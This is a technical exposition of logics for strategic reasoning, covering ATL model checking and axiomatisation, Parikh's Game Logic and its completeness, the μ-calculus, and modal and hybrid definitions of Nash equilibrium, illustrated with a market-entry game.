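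The model-checking algorithm computes these sets step by step. For G, it starts with the states where φ is true and removes those from which C cannot force play to stay in the set. For F, it starts with the same states and adds those from which C can force play into the set. It stops when a round changes nothing. Here are three computations for the train:

| | controller keeps the train out: ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩G out | train gets in: ⟨⟨train⟩⟩F inside | both together get it in: ⟨⟨train, controller⟩⟩F inside |
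|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | away, waiting, cleared | inside | inside |
| **Round 1** | away, waiting | cleared, inside | cleared, inside |
| **Round 2** | no change | no change | waiting, cleared, inside |
| **Round 3** | | | all four states |
| **Round 4** | | | no change |

In the first column, "cleared" leaves the set because the train can enter from there. "Away" stays because both of its next states are in the set, and "waiting" stays because the controller can refuse or delay. In the second column, "cleared" joins the set because the train can choose to enter, but "waiting" does not, because the controller chooses there.

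The first two results are complementary because, from each state, either the train can get in or the controller can keep it out. Likewise, in every turn-based structure and for every ATL* goal, either one side can force the goal or the other can prevent it. This extends Zermelo's theorem to endless play. The general claim can fail when players move simultaneously, as in matching pennies.

The computation also yields the strategies. For G, the coalition makes any move that keeps play inside the final set. For F, it makes a move that leads to a state added in an earlier round. Both strategies depend only on the current state, which is why coalitions in ATL do not need memory.

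Each round except the last adds or removes at least one state, so there are at most a few more rounds than states. With careful bookkeeping, the total time is proportional to the length of the formula times the number of transitions in the structure. The number of transitions grows quickly with the number of players. Ten players with two moves each have 1,024 combinations of moves at a single state. Model checking for ATL* is 2EXPTIME-complete.

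### A complete proof system for ATL

Goranko and van Drimmelen (2006), in *Complete axiomatization and decidability of alternating-time temporal logic*, gave a complete axiomatisation. It contains the axioms of Coalition Logic, with ⟨⟨C⟩⟩X in place of [C], and the fixed-point laws for G and U. Two further axioms make the first fixed point the greatest and the second the least:

- ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(θ → (φ ∧ ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Xθ)) → ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(θ → ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Gφ)
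- ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G((ψ ∨ (φ ∧ ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Xθ)) → θ) → ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(⟨⟨C⟩⟩(φ U ψ) → θ)

The first means that if φ is true in every θ-state, and from each θ-state C can force the next state to be a θ-state, then C can keep φ true forever from any θ-state. The second means that if θ is true wherever ψ is true, and also wherever φ is true and C can force θ next, then θ is true wherever C can force "φ until ψ".

To prove completeness, one takes a formula that the system does not refute and builds a tree in which it is true. Each node is labelled with a consistent set of formulas from a finite list, and the moves at that node must give every coalition the powers that the label describes. The basic idea is that each player votes for one formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Xφ from the label. If all members of C vote for this formula, φ goes into the label of the next node. Since each player has only one vote, coalitions that win their votes have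 no members in common, and superadditivity guarantees that the formulas they add are consistent with one another.

The harder part is to make sure that every "until" comes true after finitely many steps. Let θ describe all the labels from which a finite tree can fulfil "φ until ψ". This θ satisfies the condition of the second axiom above, so it describes every label that contains ⟨⟨C⟩⟩(φ U ψ). Each of these labels therefore has a finite tree that fulfils "φ until ψ", and these trees can be joined into one infinite tree.

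Van Drimmelen (2003), in *Satisfiability in Alternating-time Temporal Logic*, had already proved that every satisfiable ATL formula is true in a tree with a bounded number of branches at each node. An automaton can search for such a tree in exponential time. No essentially faster method exists, because CTL is a fragment of ATL and satisfiability in CTL is EXPTIME-complete. Satisfiability in ATL is therefore EXPTIME-complete for a fixed set of players. If the set is not fixed in advance, the same construction takes doubly exponential time, but Walther, Lutz and colleagues (2006), in *ATL is Indeed ExpTime-complete*, proved that this case is in EXPTIME too. For ATL*, satisfiability is 2EXPTIME-complete, the same as model checking.

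### A formula for having a winning strategy

The modal μ-calculus adds variables and fixed-point formulas to modal logic. The formula μx.φ(x) stands for the least set x that equals φ(x), and νx.φ(x) for the greatest. Each occurrence of x in φ(x) must be under an even number of negations, so that enlarging x never shrinks φ(x). Both fixed points then exist by the Knaster–Tarski theorem.

Unlike the language of single moves, the μ-calculus has one formula that means "A can win" in every finite game. Write ◇ for "after some move" and □ for "after every move":

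μx.(winₐ ∨ (turnₐ ∧ ◇x) ∨ (turnₑ ∧ □x)).

A can win if A has already won, or if it is A's turn and some move leads to a position where A can win, or if it is E's turn and every move leads to one. (We set turnₑ to false at endpoints because □x is trivially true where there are no moves.) This is the same computation as for the train. The first round finds the positions where A has won, the next adds those from which A can win in one move, and so on until nothing changes. In a finite tree, the rounds proceed from the endpoints up to the root.

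### Game Logic

Rohit Parikh introduced Game Logic in the 1980s. In ATL the structure fixes the game, and formulas describe what coalitions can do in it. In Game Logic the formulas contain the games themselves. There are two players, Angel and Demon, and ⟨γ⟩φ means that Angel has a strategy in the game γ that ensures φ at the end. Games are built from atomic ones with five operations:

- γ ; δ: play γ, then δ;
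- γ ∪ δ: Angel chooses which of the two to play;
- γ*: play γ repeatedly, with Angel deciding before each round whether to stop;
- γᵈ: play γ with the roles exchanged;
- ψ?: Angel loses at once if ψ is false, and otherwise play continues.

Demon's choice between γ and δ, written γ ∩ δ, needs no separate operation because it can be defined as (γᵈ ∪ δᵈ)ᵈ. The outer ᵈ swaps the players' roles so that Demon makes the choice, and the inner ones restore the roles within γ and δ. In γ*, Angel loses if she keeps repeating γ forever.

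Parikh's proof system has an axiom for each operation:

- ⟨γ ; δ⟩φ ↔ ⟨γ⟩⟨δ⟩φ
- ⟨γ ∪ δ⟩φ ↔ ⟨γ⟩φ ∨ ⟨δ⟩φ
- ⟨ψ?⟩φ ↔ ψ ∧ φ
- ⟨γᵈ⟩φ ↔ ¬⟨γ⟩¬φ
- (φ ∨ ⟨γ⟩⟨γ*⟩φ) → ⟨γ*⟩φ

There are two rules besides modus ponens. One derives ⟨γ⟩φ → ⟨γ⟩ψ from φ → ψ. The other derives ⟨γ*⟩φ → ψ from (φ ∨ ⟨γ⟩ψ) → ψ, which makes ⟨γ*⟩φ a least fixed point. The axiom for γᵈ assumes that games are determined, so Demon can force whatever Angel cannot prevent.

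With the entrant as Angel and the incumbent as Demon, the entry game is out ∪ (enter ; (fight ∩ accommodate)). The axioms reduce the claim that the entrant can force "peace" to

⟨out⟩peace ∨ ⟨enter⟩(⟨fight⟩peace ∧ ⟨accommodate⟩peace),

which is false, since staying out does not lead to "peace" and neither does fighting. The same reduction for "no war" gives a true formula, because ⟨out⟩¬war is true.

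To translate Game Logic into the μ-calculus, suppose that each atomic game is a single move by Angel. Then ⟨g⟩ becomes ◇ for g-moves, written ◇g, and ⟨gᵈ⟩ becomes □g, because after the exchange Demon makes the move. Take ⟨(g ; hᵈ)*⟩p, in which Angel makes a g-move, Demon makes an h-move, and they repeat this until Angel stops. The set x of states where Angel can force p is the least one in which p is already true or another round leads back into x. A round contributes ⟨g⟩⟨hᵈ⟩x, so the translation is

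μx.(p ∨ ◇g □h x).

If Demon controls a repetition, the result is a greatest fixed point. When one player's repetition is nested inside the other's, least and greatest fixed points alternate. For example, when Demon decides how often to play g* ; h, Angel can keep p true between rounds if νx.(p ∧ μy.(◇h x ∨ ◇g y)) holds. Over ordinary modal models, Game Logic reaches every level of this alternation.

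Game Logic still cannot express everything that the μ-calculus can. Every Game Logic formula can be translated into a μ-calculus formula that uses and reuses only two fixed-point variables, but some μ-calculus properties need more than two.

### Is Parikh's system complete?

Parikh conjectured that the system is complete. Proofs existed for the language without exchange of roles and for the language without repetition, but the usual methods did not work when the language had both. In *Completeness for Game Logic*, Enqvist, Hansen and colleagues (2019) presented a proof for the full language. They translated each valid formula into the μ-calculus, took a proof of the translation in a system called Clo, and converted it step by step into a proof in Parikh's system. The argument depended on a theorem by Bahareh Afshari and Graham Leigh that Clo proves every valid formula of the μ-calculus.

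Kloibhofer (2023), in *A note on the incompleteness of Afshari & Leigh's system Clo*, showed that it does not. The counterexample is α ∨ β, where α and β are greatest fixed points that satisfy

α ↔ ◇(¬p ∧ χ), β ↔ □(p ∧ χ), with χ = □α ∨ ◇β.

To see why α ∨ β is valid, suppose it holds at all later states. Then χ holds at every next state, because either β is true at one of that state's successors or α is true at all of them. With χ true at every next state, α ∨ β amounts to ◇¬p ∨ □p, which is always true. The reasoning is circular, but this is legitimate for greatest fixed points.

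Clo also lets a branch of a proof stop when it returns to an earlier step, but only if labels on the formulas show that one particular greatest fixed point recurs all the way round the loop. A proof of α ∨ β keeps returning to the pair α, β. On one branch both members of the new pair come from the old α, and on another both come from the old β. Whichever formula the proof labels, some branch loses the label and has to continue, so the proof never ends.

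The other steps of the 2019 argument do not depend on Clo's completeness, so they still convert any Clo proof of a translated formula into a proof in Parikh's system. But some valid formulas may have no Clo proof to convert.

Clo's incompleteness does not affect Igor Walukiewicz's proof that Dexter Kozen's axioms for the μ-calculus are complete, because that proof uses a different method. *Tableau Consequence under Positive Contexts* (Tamura, 2026) reconstructs the proof in a new way. *Cycles with Annotations* (Kloibhofer, 2026) shows that Clo becomes complete if one more rule, called cut, is added. Cut lets a proof use an auxiliary formula that does not come from the formula to be proved.

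Neither result repairs the proof for Game Logic. The auxiliary formula in a cut may have no equivalent in Game Logic, so it may be impossible to convert. Walukiewicz's method first rewrites every formula in a special normal form, and Enqvist and colleagues think it unlikely that Game Logic, whose language is more rigid, has a similar normal form.

An abstract titled *Determined game logic is complete* announces a separate proof of Parikh's conjecture. It starts from a complete system for games that may end in a draw, adds an axiom that rules draws out, and derives the result from Parikh's axioms. However, *Many-valued coalgebraic dynamic logics* (2025) still describes completeness as open, and Kloibhofer lists it as an open question in 2026.

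### Closing the gap with the μ-calculus

A complete proof system for Game Logic does exist if one adds to Parikh's. Abou El Wafa and Platzer (2024), in *Complete Game Logic with Sabotage*, introduce a move ∼a that claims the atomic game a for Angel. If Demon later tries to play a, Demon loses, while Angel can skip it safely. Demon can win the claim back with a sabotage move of the same kind. In one of their examples, Demon sabotages one of two bridges and Angel then has to cross a river:

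(∼aᵈ ∩ ∼bᵈ) ; (a ∪ b).

Angel can get across by taking the other bridge, but cannot force arrival at a place that only one of them leads to.

Game Logic with sabotage is exactly as expressive as the μ-calculus. Claims on atomic games replace the fixed-point variables that Game Logic lacks, because they let earlier play determine what happens when the players reach the same game again. Abou El Wafa and Platzer give a proof system for Game Logic with sabotage and derive its completeness from that of the μ-calculus. From this they obtain a complete extension of Parikh's system, which is, to their knowledge, the only complete proof system for Game Logic.

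The gap also closes, without sabotage, in first-order versions of the two logics. These have variables for objects such as numbers, quantifiers over them, and games that change the variables' values. *First-Order Game Logic and Modal Mu-Calculus* (2022) showed that the two are equally expressive. *Differential Equations as Fixpoints and Games* (Abou El Wafa and Platzer 2025) proves this for a general class of atomic games and shows that the two logics also have the same deductive power. Its translations turn proofs in either logic into proofs in the other, and a formula translated there and back is provably equivalent to the original. Extra fixed-point variables add no expressive power in the first-order μ-calculus, so the limit on them that makes propositional Game Logic weaker no longer matters.

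## How can Nash equilibrium be stated in a game of one simultaneous move?

Coalition Logic, ATL and Game Logic have modalities for what players can bring about, but none for their preferences. To define Nash equilibrium, a language needs a way to express preferences and a way to vary one player's choice while the others' choices stay fixed.

### A payoff table as a modal model

Van Benthem, Pacuit and Roy (2011), in *Toward a Theory of Play*, treat the cells of a payoff table as possible worlds and define three relations between cells for each player i. Each relation has a modality:

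- [keepᵢ]φ is true at a cell if φ is true at every cell where i makes the same choice as here;
- [switchᵢ]φ is true at a cell if φ is true at every cell where all the other players make the same choices as here;
- [≥ᵢ]φ is true at a cell if φ is true at every cell that is at least as good for i as this one.

With angle brackets, φ needs to be true in at least one of these cells. The modalities [>ᵢ] and ⟨>ᵢ⟩ cover the cells that are strictly better for i. Every relation except > links each cell to itself, so "switching" includes staying at the same cell.

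Here is the entry game again, with the entrant as player 1 and the incumbent as player 2. Each cell shows the outcome and both players' payoffs, with the entrant's first.

| | Incumbent: fight | Incumbent: accommodate |
|---|---|---|
| **Entrant: stay out** | out (0, 2) | out (0, 2) |
| **Entrant: enter** | war (−1, −1) | peace (1, 1) |

At the cell (stay out, fight), the formula [keep₁]out is true because both cells in the upper row are "out". The formula ⟨switch₁⟩war is true because the entrant would get a price war by entering. The formula ⟨>₁⟩peace is true because the entrant prefers peace to staying out, although it cannot get peace by changing only its own choice.

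The first two modalities are enough to define forcing. [keepᵢ] works like the STIT logic modality for what i's present choice guarantees, and ⟨switchᵢ⟩ lets i make a different choice first. So ⟨switchᵢ⟩[keepᵢ]φ means that i can force φ. The reverse order, [keepᵢ]⟨switchᵢ⟩φ, means only that for every combination of choices by the others, i has a reply that makes φ true. In matching pennies, for example, each player has a winning reply to either choice by the other.

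### The laws of the grid

Making the same choice is an equivalence relation, so [keepᵢ] and [switchᵢ] obey the standard modal system S5. For [keepᵢ], its characteristic laws are

[keepᵢ]φ → φ, [keepᵢ]φ → [keepᵢ][keepᵢ]φ and φ → [keepᵢ]⟨keepᵢ⟩φ.

Preference is reflexive and transitive but not symmetric. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) matches reflexivity with the law φ → ⟨≥ᵢ⟩φ and transitivity with the law ⟨≥ᵢ⟩⟨≥ᵢ⟩φ → ⟨≥ᵢ⟩φ.

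A further law comes from the shape of the table:

[keepᵢ][switchᵢ]φ ↔ [switchᵢ][keepᵢ]φ.

In a table for two players, [keep₁] covers a row and [switch₁] covers a column. Moving along a row and a column, in either order, can lead to any cell, so both sides of the law mean that φ is true in every cell.

This gives the language a modality for "at every cell", and hence also one for "at some cell", written E. With E it can express that any two cells are comparable for player i, as they always are when preferences come from payoffs:

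(Ep ∧ Eq) → (E(p ∧ ⟨≥ᵢ⟩q) ∨ E(q ∧ ⟨≥ᵢ⟩p)).

The preference modalities cannot express this by themselves, because they describe only the cells that are at least as good as the current one.

The grid law depends on the players' choices being independent. Suppose both firms have ruled out a price war, so we delete the cell (enter, fight). From (stay out, fight), we can reach "peace" by moving along the row and then down the column, so ⟨keep₁⟩⟨switch₁⟩peace is true. But ⟨switch₁⟩⟨keep₁⟩peace is false, because the entrant has no alternative in the column "fight". *Toward a Theory of Play* uses tables with missing cells to model choices that depend on one another. The logic of such tables has S5 for each relation and no grid law, which makes it much simpler than the undecidable logic of full tables with three or more players.

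### Why the basic language cannot define best response

A player's choice is a best response if no cell they could switch to is strictly better for them. The language can describe the cells player i could switch to with ⟨switchᵢ⟩ and the cells that are better for i with ⟨>ᵢ⟩, but it has no direct way to express that a single cell is both.

For example, let "entry" be true in the lower row of the entry game. At (stay out, fight), ⟨switch₁⟩entry is true because the entrant can switch to the cell "war", and ⟨>₁⟩entry is true because the entrant prefers the cell "peace". But the entrant has no better alternative, because no single cell makes both formulas true.

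According to *Toward a Theory of Play*, one can prove that no formula of this language defines best response. A single game is enough to show it. Player 2 names a whole number n, and player 1 chooses whether to receive n dollars or n + 1. Player 2 receives nothing in either case. Suppose also that each basic statement is true at every cell or at none. Then the same holds for every formula:

- Negation, conjunction and the other connectives cannot produce a difference between cells where there was none.
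- If φ is true everywhere, ⟨keepᵢ⟩φ, ⟨switchᵢ⟩φ and ⟨≥ᵢ⟩φ are true everywhere. So is ⟨>₁⟩φ, because player 2 could always have named a larger number.
- ⟨>₂⟩φ is false everywhere, because player 2 is indifferent between all cells.
- If φ is false everywhere, all these formulas are false everywhere.

So every formula has the same truth value at all cells. Taking n + 1 dollars is always a best response and taking n dollars never is, so no formula defines best response. The Nash equilibria are exactly the cells where player 1 takes n + 1 dollars, so no formula defines equilibrium either.

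The argument uses a simple bisimulation. A bisimulation links points of models so that linked points agree on all basic statements, and for every step from one, there is a step of the same kind from the other that leads to a linked point. Linked points therefore satisfy the same modal formulas. In the game with numbers, the bisimulation links every cell to every other.

In finite tables, a formula can find its bearings from the highest payoff. Matching pennies has only two payoff levels, and player 1's choice is a best response there exactly when this formula is true:

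⟨>₁⟩⊤ → [switch₁]⟨>₁⟩⊤.

At a Nash equilibrium, if player 1 is not already at the highest payoff, no alternative leads to it. More payoff levels require more conditions of this kind. No single formula works for all finite tables, just as no single formula about moves means "A can win" in all finite trees.

### Combining deviation and preference

The most direct remedy is a modality for the intersection of the two relations. Let [switchᵢ ∩ >ᵢ]φ mean that φ is true at every cell that is both an alternative for i and strictly better for i. Since ⊥ is never true, [switchᵢ ∩ >ᵢ]⊥ means that there is no such cell. A cell is therefore a Nash equilibrium if the following formula is true there for every player i:

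[switchᵢ ∩ >ᵢ]⊥.

Van Benthem and Klein call this perhaps the simplest illuminating approach, but their printed formula uses the relation for keeping a player's own choice fixed instead of the one for changing it. The printed formula would therefore count (stay out, accommodate) as an equilibrium, because neither firm would be better off if only the other firm changed its choice.

Another remedy uses basic statements for the strategies. *Everything Else Being Equal* (van Benthem, Girard and Roy, 2009) develops a logic of preferences with other things held equal. Its modality for strict preference carries a set Γ of formulas and leads only to better cells that agree with the current one on every formula in Γ. If Γ consists of statements about which strategies the other players choose, and the modality leads to no better cell for a player, then that player's current strategy is a best response.

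For a finite set Γ, they show that the basic language can already express this modality, by going through the possible cases. In the entry game, the entrant could do better by switching exactly when this is true:

(fight ∧ ⟨>₁⟩fight) ∨ (accommodate ∧ ⟨>₁⟩accommodate).

At (stay out, accommodate), the second half is true because "peace" is better for the entrant and is also in the column "accommodate". At (stay out, fight), both halves are false. The formula works only in tables where the incumbent's choices are labelled "fight" and "accommodate", so it does not contradict the undefinability result. Van Benthem, Girard and Roy also prove a complete axiomatisation of their logic for finite sets Γ. They present their definition of equilibrium as another solution to a problem that others had already solved.

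An earlier solution, *A modal characterization of Nash equilibrium* (2003) by Harrenstein, van der Hoek, Meyer and Witteveen, deals with games in extensive form. According to Naumov and Tao's *A Modal Logic for Reasoning about Economic Policies*, its logic has modalities for the states that a player likes at least as much as the present one, the result of following prescribed strategies, and the states that play can reach if only one player may deviate. Harrenstein and colleagues proved this logic complete too.

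In *Model checking strategic equilibria*, Troquard, van der Hoek and Wooldridge argue that names for strategies complicate a language. They propose a logic that can express equilibrium in pure strategies without such names.

Another way to avoid the problem is to add a basic statement bestᵢ for each player i, true at exactly the cells where i's action is a best response. Equilibrium is then the conjunction of these statements. This does not define a best response, because whoever builds the model has to find the best responses first, but the statements do obey laws. For example, every finite table for two players contains a cycle of cells in which the players take turns switching to a best response. In matching pennies, the cycle goes through all four cells, as the losing player turns over their coin each time. At a pure equilibrium, the cycle can consist of a single cell.

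### Naming the current cell

An intersection is unnecessary if the formula can refer back to the cell where it started. In hybrid logic, which adds names for points to modal logic, the operator ↓x gives the current cell the name x. The statement x is then true at that cell and nowhere else. A cell is a Nash equilibrium if the following formula is true there for every player i:

↓x.[switchᵢ]⟨≥ᵢ⟩x.

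To evaluate it, we name the current cell x, go to each cell that i could switch to, and check that x is among the cells at least as good for i as that one. At (stay out, fight), the only other cell the entrant can switch to is "war", with a payoff of −1. All four cells are at least as good for the entrant as "war", so x is among them. The incumbent can switch only to the other "out" cell, with a payoff of 2. Both "out" cells are at least as good for the incumbent as that one, so x is again among them and is therefore an equilibrium. The table gives the results for all four cells.

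| Cell named x | Entrant's alternative | Is x at least as good for the entrant? | Incumbent's alternative | Is x at least as good for the incumbent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **stay out, fight** | war | yes (0 against −1) | out | yes (2 against 2) |
| **stay out, accommodate** | peace | no (0 against 1) | out | yes (2 against 2) |
| **enter, fight** | out | no (−1 against 0) | peace | no (−1 against 1) |
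| **enter, accommodate** | out | yes (1 against 0) | war | yes (1 against −1) |

The formula is true for both firms at (stay out, fight) and (enter, accommodate), which are the two pure equilibria.

This definition agrees with the one that uses intersection as long as every player can compare any two cells. If a player could not compare x with some alternative, the formula with ↓x would be false, because x would not be at least as good as that alternative. The formula with the intersection could still be true, because the alternative would not be strictly better than x.

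Names make a language much more expressive. Van Benthem, van Otterloo and Roy (2005), in *Preference logic, conditionals and solution concepts in games*, define equilibrium at a cell that already has a name, and they consider adding operators like ↓x. They warn that a preference language with such operators may become just another notation for first-order logic, which has variables for cells and can quantify over them. Defining equilibrium takes only one name per formula, but a language that allows any number of names loses the simplicity that made modal logic attractive.

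### What players know at an equilibrium

Suppose each player has chosen but has not yet seen the others' choices. Player i then considers possible exactly the cells that contain i's choice, so [keepᵢ]φ means that i knows φ.

In terms of knowledge, [switchᵢ]φ also means that the other players would know φ if they told one another their choices. At an equilibrium x, they would know that x is at least as good for i as anything i could switch to, or as van Benthem and colleagues put it, "others know what is best for you". With two players, [switchᵢ]φ means that the other player knows φ. With three, [switch₁] covers the cells that share both player 2's and player 3's choices, so its relation is again an intersection of two relations. Van Benthem and colleagues suspect, but do not prove, that equilibrium cannot be defined from preferences and the knowledge of individual players alone.

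Players at an equilibrium may not know that they are at one. At (enter, accommodate), the entrant considers (enter, fight) possible, and the incumbent considers (stay out, accommodate) possible. Neither of these is an equilibrium, so neither firm knows that they are at an equilibrium. The same is true at (stay out, fight).

Players can, however, know weaker facts, such as that their choice may turn out to be a best response. The formula ⟨keepᵢ⟩bestᵢ expresses this. By the laws of S5 it implies [keepᵢ]⟨keepᵢ⟩bestᵢ, so player i knows it whenever it is true.

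Players' choices are sure to form a Nash equilibrium if all players are rational, know the payoffs and know what the others have chosen. Here, a player is rational if they do not choose a strategy while knowing that another would be better. If the choices did not form an equilibrium, some player would have a better strategy against the others' choices. That player would know this, because they know the payoffs and what the others chose, and so would not be rational. To express this argument, we need models in which several states can share a strategy profile but differ in what the players know, because in the table itself a player never knows the choice of an opponent who has more than one strategy.

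*A modal logic of epistemic games*, by Lorini and Schwarzentruber, derives theorems of this kind in a formal proof system with modalities for joint action, preference and knowledge. It does the same for the repeated deletion of strictly dominated strategies. A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy is better whatever the opponents do. A formal derivation shows exactly which assumptions about knowledge a theorem uses. The logic has a separate axiom for each assumption about what players know of the game, such as that they know one another's preferences.

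### Laws about the set of equilibria

Some logics assume the definition of equilibrium and study how equilibria relate to one another. Nash called the equilibria of a two-player game interchangeable if, whenever (a, b) and (a′, b′) are equilibria, (a, b′) and (a′, b) are too. This always holds in games where payoffs sum to zero, but not in the entry game. There, (enter, accommodate) and (stay out, fight) are equilibria, while (enter, fight) leads to a price war and is not an equilibrium.

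Naumov and Protzman, in *Conditional Interchangeability of Nash Equilibria*, extend the definition to sets of players. For disjoint sets A and B, the formula A ∥ B means that for any two equilibria e₁ and e₂, there is an equilibrium in which the members of A play as in e₁ and the members of B play as in e₂. They credit Naumov and Nicholls with a proof that four axioms are complete for this relation:

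| Name | Axiom |
|---|---|
| Empty set | A ∥ ∅ |
| Symmetry | A ∥ B → B ∥ A |
| Monotonicity | A ∥ (B ∪ C) → A ∥ B |
| Exchange | (A ∪ B) ∥ C → (A ∥ B → A ∥ (B ∪ C)) |

Only exchange takes some work to prove. Given equilibria e₁ and e₂, A ∥ B implies that some equilibrium e₃ agrees with e₁ on A and with e₂ on B. Applying (A ∪ B) ∥ C to e₃ and e₂ then gives an equilibrium that agrees with e₃ on A and B, and with e₂ on C. This equilibrium therefore agrees with e₁ on A and with e₂ on both B and C.

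The same four axioms are complete for independence between sets of random variables. So for these formulas, interchangeable equilibria and independent random variables have the same logic.

The match no longer holds once conditions are added. Naumov and Protzman study interchangeability after one player has publicly committed to a strategy, and give a complete axiomatisation for this case. In one example, three players each choose a whole number, and each receives a dollar if all three numbers are even or all three are odd. The equilibria are exactly the profiles where everyone is paid. Suppose the second player commits to 2. Then (1, 2, 1) becomes an equilibrium, although nobody is paid, because neither of the other players can change the outcome alone. (0, 2, 0) is also an equilibrium, but (1, 2, 0) is not, so the first and third players are not interchangeable after the commitment. They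 would be interchangeable if we only selected the original equilibria in which the second player chooses 2.

Naumov and Tao consider policies that change the payoffs, such as taxes. Their formula [p]φ is true at an equilibrium if φ is true in every pure equilibrium of the game after policy p. One of their four modal axioms is

[p∗q]φ → [p][q]φ,

where p∗q is the combination of both policies. The converse fails because a policy can leave a game without any pure equilibrium. In that case [p][q]φ is trivially true, but adding q may create an equilibrium in which φ is false.

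### Axioms that single out Nash equilibrium

The axioms of a logic for games are formulas that are true in every game. Game theorists also use "axiom" for a requirement on solution concepts. A solution concept, such as Nash equilibrium, is a rule that assigns to each game a set of strategy profiles, called its solutions. An axiomatic characterisation of a solution concept is a theorem that it is the only one that meets all the requirements, not a proof system. The requirements typically compare the solutions of different games.

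Crescenzi (2026), in *A choice-based axiomatization of Nash equilibrium*, gives such a characterisation with four axioms:

- **Joint dominance.** If each player's strategy in a profile is at least as good as all their others whatever the opponents do, the profile is a solution.
- **Invariance to strictly dominated strategies.** Removing strictly dominated strategies does not change the set of solutions.
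- **Independence of irrelevant strategies.** A solution remains a solution when other strategies are removed from the game.
- **Merging consistency.** If a profile is a solution of two smaller games, it is a solution of the game that results from merging them, in which each player has their strategies from both.

The last two axioms come from the theory of individual choice. If someone would choose an item from a large menu, they should also choose it from a smaller menu that still contains it. If they would choose it from each of two menus, they should choose it from the two combined.

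The entry game illustrates both halves of the proof. To see that every solution must be an equilibrium, suppose that a rule selects (stay out, accommodate). If we remove the incumbent's strategy "fight", the profile is still a solution by independence. In this smaller game, "stay out" is strictly dominated, since it gives the entrant 0 and "enter" gives 1. By invariance, removing "stay out" leaves the solutions unchanged, which is impossible because the profile no longer exists. The same argument works for any profile from which some player would gain by switching.

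The profile (stay out, fight) illustrates why every equilibrium must be a solution. In the game with only the column "fight", the incumbent has no choice and staying out is best for the entrant, so the profile is a solution by joint dominance. In the game with only the row "stay out", the entrant has no choice and fighting is as good for the incumbent as accommodating, so the profile is a solution there too. Merging the column and the row gives the whole table, so by merging consistency the profile is a solution of the entry game. With more players, the proof adds one player's strategies at a time.

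The proof requires the rule to cover these smaller games as well as the original. The games may have infinitely many strategies, and a mixed strategy can count as one of them.

Crescenzi also shows that none of the four axioms follows from the other three. A rule that never selects anything violates only joint dominance, and a rule that selects every profile violates only invariance. Another rule selects the equilibria and every profile that gives all players the same payoffs as some equilibrium. In the entry game, it selects (stay out, accommodate), which has the same payoffs as (stay out, fight). If the incumbent lost the option to fight, (stay out, accommodate) would no longer qualify, so this rule violates independence. The rule that selects strong equilibria, from which no coalition can deviate to the benefit of all its members, violates merging consistency. A profile can be a strong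 equilibrium when the game is restricted to its row or to its column, where only one player has a choice, but both players may still gain by deviating together in the full table.

The second half of the proof uses only joint dominance and merging consistency. Any rule that selects fewer profiles than Nash equilibrium must therefore violate at least one of these two axioms. This includes every rule that rejects (stay out, fight) on the grounds that the incumbent's threat is not credible.

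## How can Nash equilibrium be stated when strategies run over time?

In a payoff table, a player deviates by moving to another cell. In a concurrent game structure, a player deviates by adopting a new plan for every possible history, which can lead to a different infinite run. Most logics for such games give each player i a goal γᵢ, a temporal formula such as "F inside", that a run either achieves or does not. A strategy profile is a Nash equilibrium if no player whose goal fails could achieve it by changing only their own strategy.

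### What ATL* leaves out

In ATL*, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ always means that some joint strategy of C achieves ψ against all strategies of the other players. The definition of Nash equilibrium instead fixes a strategy for each player, then varies one player's strategy at a time while the others keep theirs.

Nesting the operators does not produce this pattern, because each new ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ discards the strategies chosen before it. Goranko (2023), in *Logics for Strategic Reasoning of Socially Interacting Rational Agents*, points out that the standard semantics does not commit players to the strategies they adopted for an outer operator. Laroussinie and Markey (2014), in *Augmenting ATL with strategy contexts*, give an example with two games. In the larger one, each player has three moves, which lead to these next states:

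| | Player 2: move 1 | Player 2: move 2 | Player 2: move 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: move 1** | stay | left | left |
| **Player 1: move 2** | right | stay | right |
| **Player 1: move 3** | right | left | stay |

The smaller game has only moves 1 and 2. In the larger game, if player 1 settles on move 3, player 2 can still go left or right as they please. No move of player 1 in the smaller game leaves both options open. One might try to express the difference with

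⟨⟨1⟩⟩(⟨⟨2⟩⟩X left ∧ ⟨⟨2⟩⟩X right),

but the inner operators release player 1 from move 3, and the formula is false in both games. In fact, no ATL* formula distinguishes them. Move 3 rules out none of the three states, so it adds nothing to what player 1 can force. It matters only for what player 2 could do against it, which is the kind of fact that equilibrium depends on.

### Committing to a named strategy

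An early remedy was CATL ("counterfactual ATL"), which van der Hoek, Jamroga and Wooldridge introduced in *A Logic for Strategic Reasoning* (2005). CATL adds names for strategies and a commitment operator to ATL. The formula commitᵢ(σ, φ) means that φ would be true if player i committed to strategy σ. To evaluate it, one deletes every transition in which i departs from σ and checks φ in the remaining model. Strategies in CATL are memory-free.

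Payoffs enter through basic statements of the form uᵢ ≥ v, true at the states where player i gets at least v. In a game of one simultaneous move, σ is a best response by player 1 to player 2's strategy τ if this formula is true for every payoff v in the game:

commit₂(τ, ⟨⟨1⟩⟩X(u₁ ≥ v) → commit₁(σ, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X(u₁ ≥ v))).

Once player 2 has committed to τ, ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ expresses what player 1 can get against τ alone. The formula means that σ gets it too. In the entry game, if the incumbent commits to fighting, the entrant can get at least 0 but not 1, and staying out gets 0. If the incumbent commits to accommodating, the entrant can get 1, but not by staying out. A profile is an equilibrium if each strategy in it is a best response to the other.

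CATL describes a given profile well, but it cannot quantify over strategies, so a formula saying that some equilibrium exists has to list the profiles by name. Commitment is also irrevocable. Suppose a lone player will reach a state where they can either stop or go on. Once they commit to a strategy, it is no longer true that they will have this choice, because the commitment removes the transition that the strategy doesn't select.

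### Keeping strategies in force

ATL with strategy contexts lets players revise their choices. It evaluates each formula in a context, which records the strategies that some players are currently following. The formula ⟨·C·⟩ψ is true in a context if the members of C have strategies that guarantee ψ when combined with the strategies the context records for players outside C. These new strategies replace any the context recorded for members of C, and ψ is evaluated in the resulting context.

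With these operators, the formula from the table becomes ⟨·1·⟩(⟨·2·⟩X left ∧ ⟨·2·⟩X right). It is true in the larger game and false in the smaller one. Laroussinie and Markey express the existence of an equilibrium as follows, where N is the set of all players and ⋀ᵢ stands for a conjunction over them:

⟨·N·⟩ ⋀ᵢ (¬γᵢ → ¬⟨·i·⟩γᵢ).

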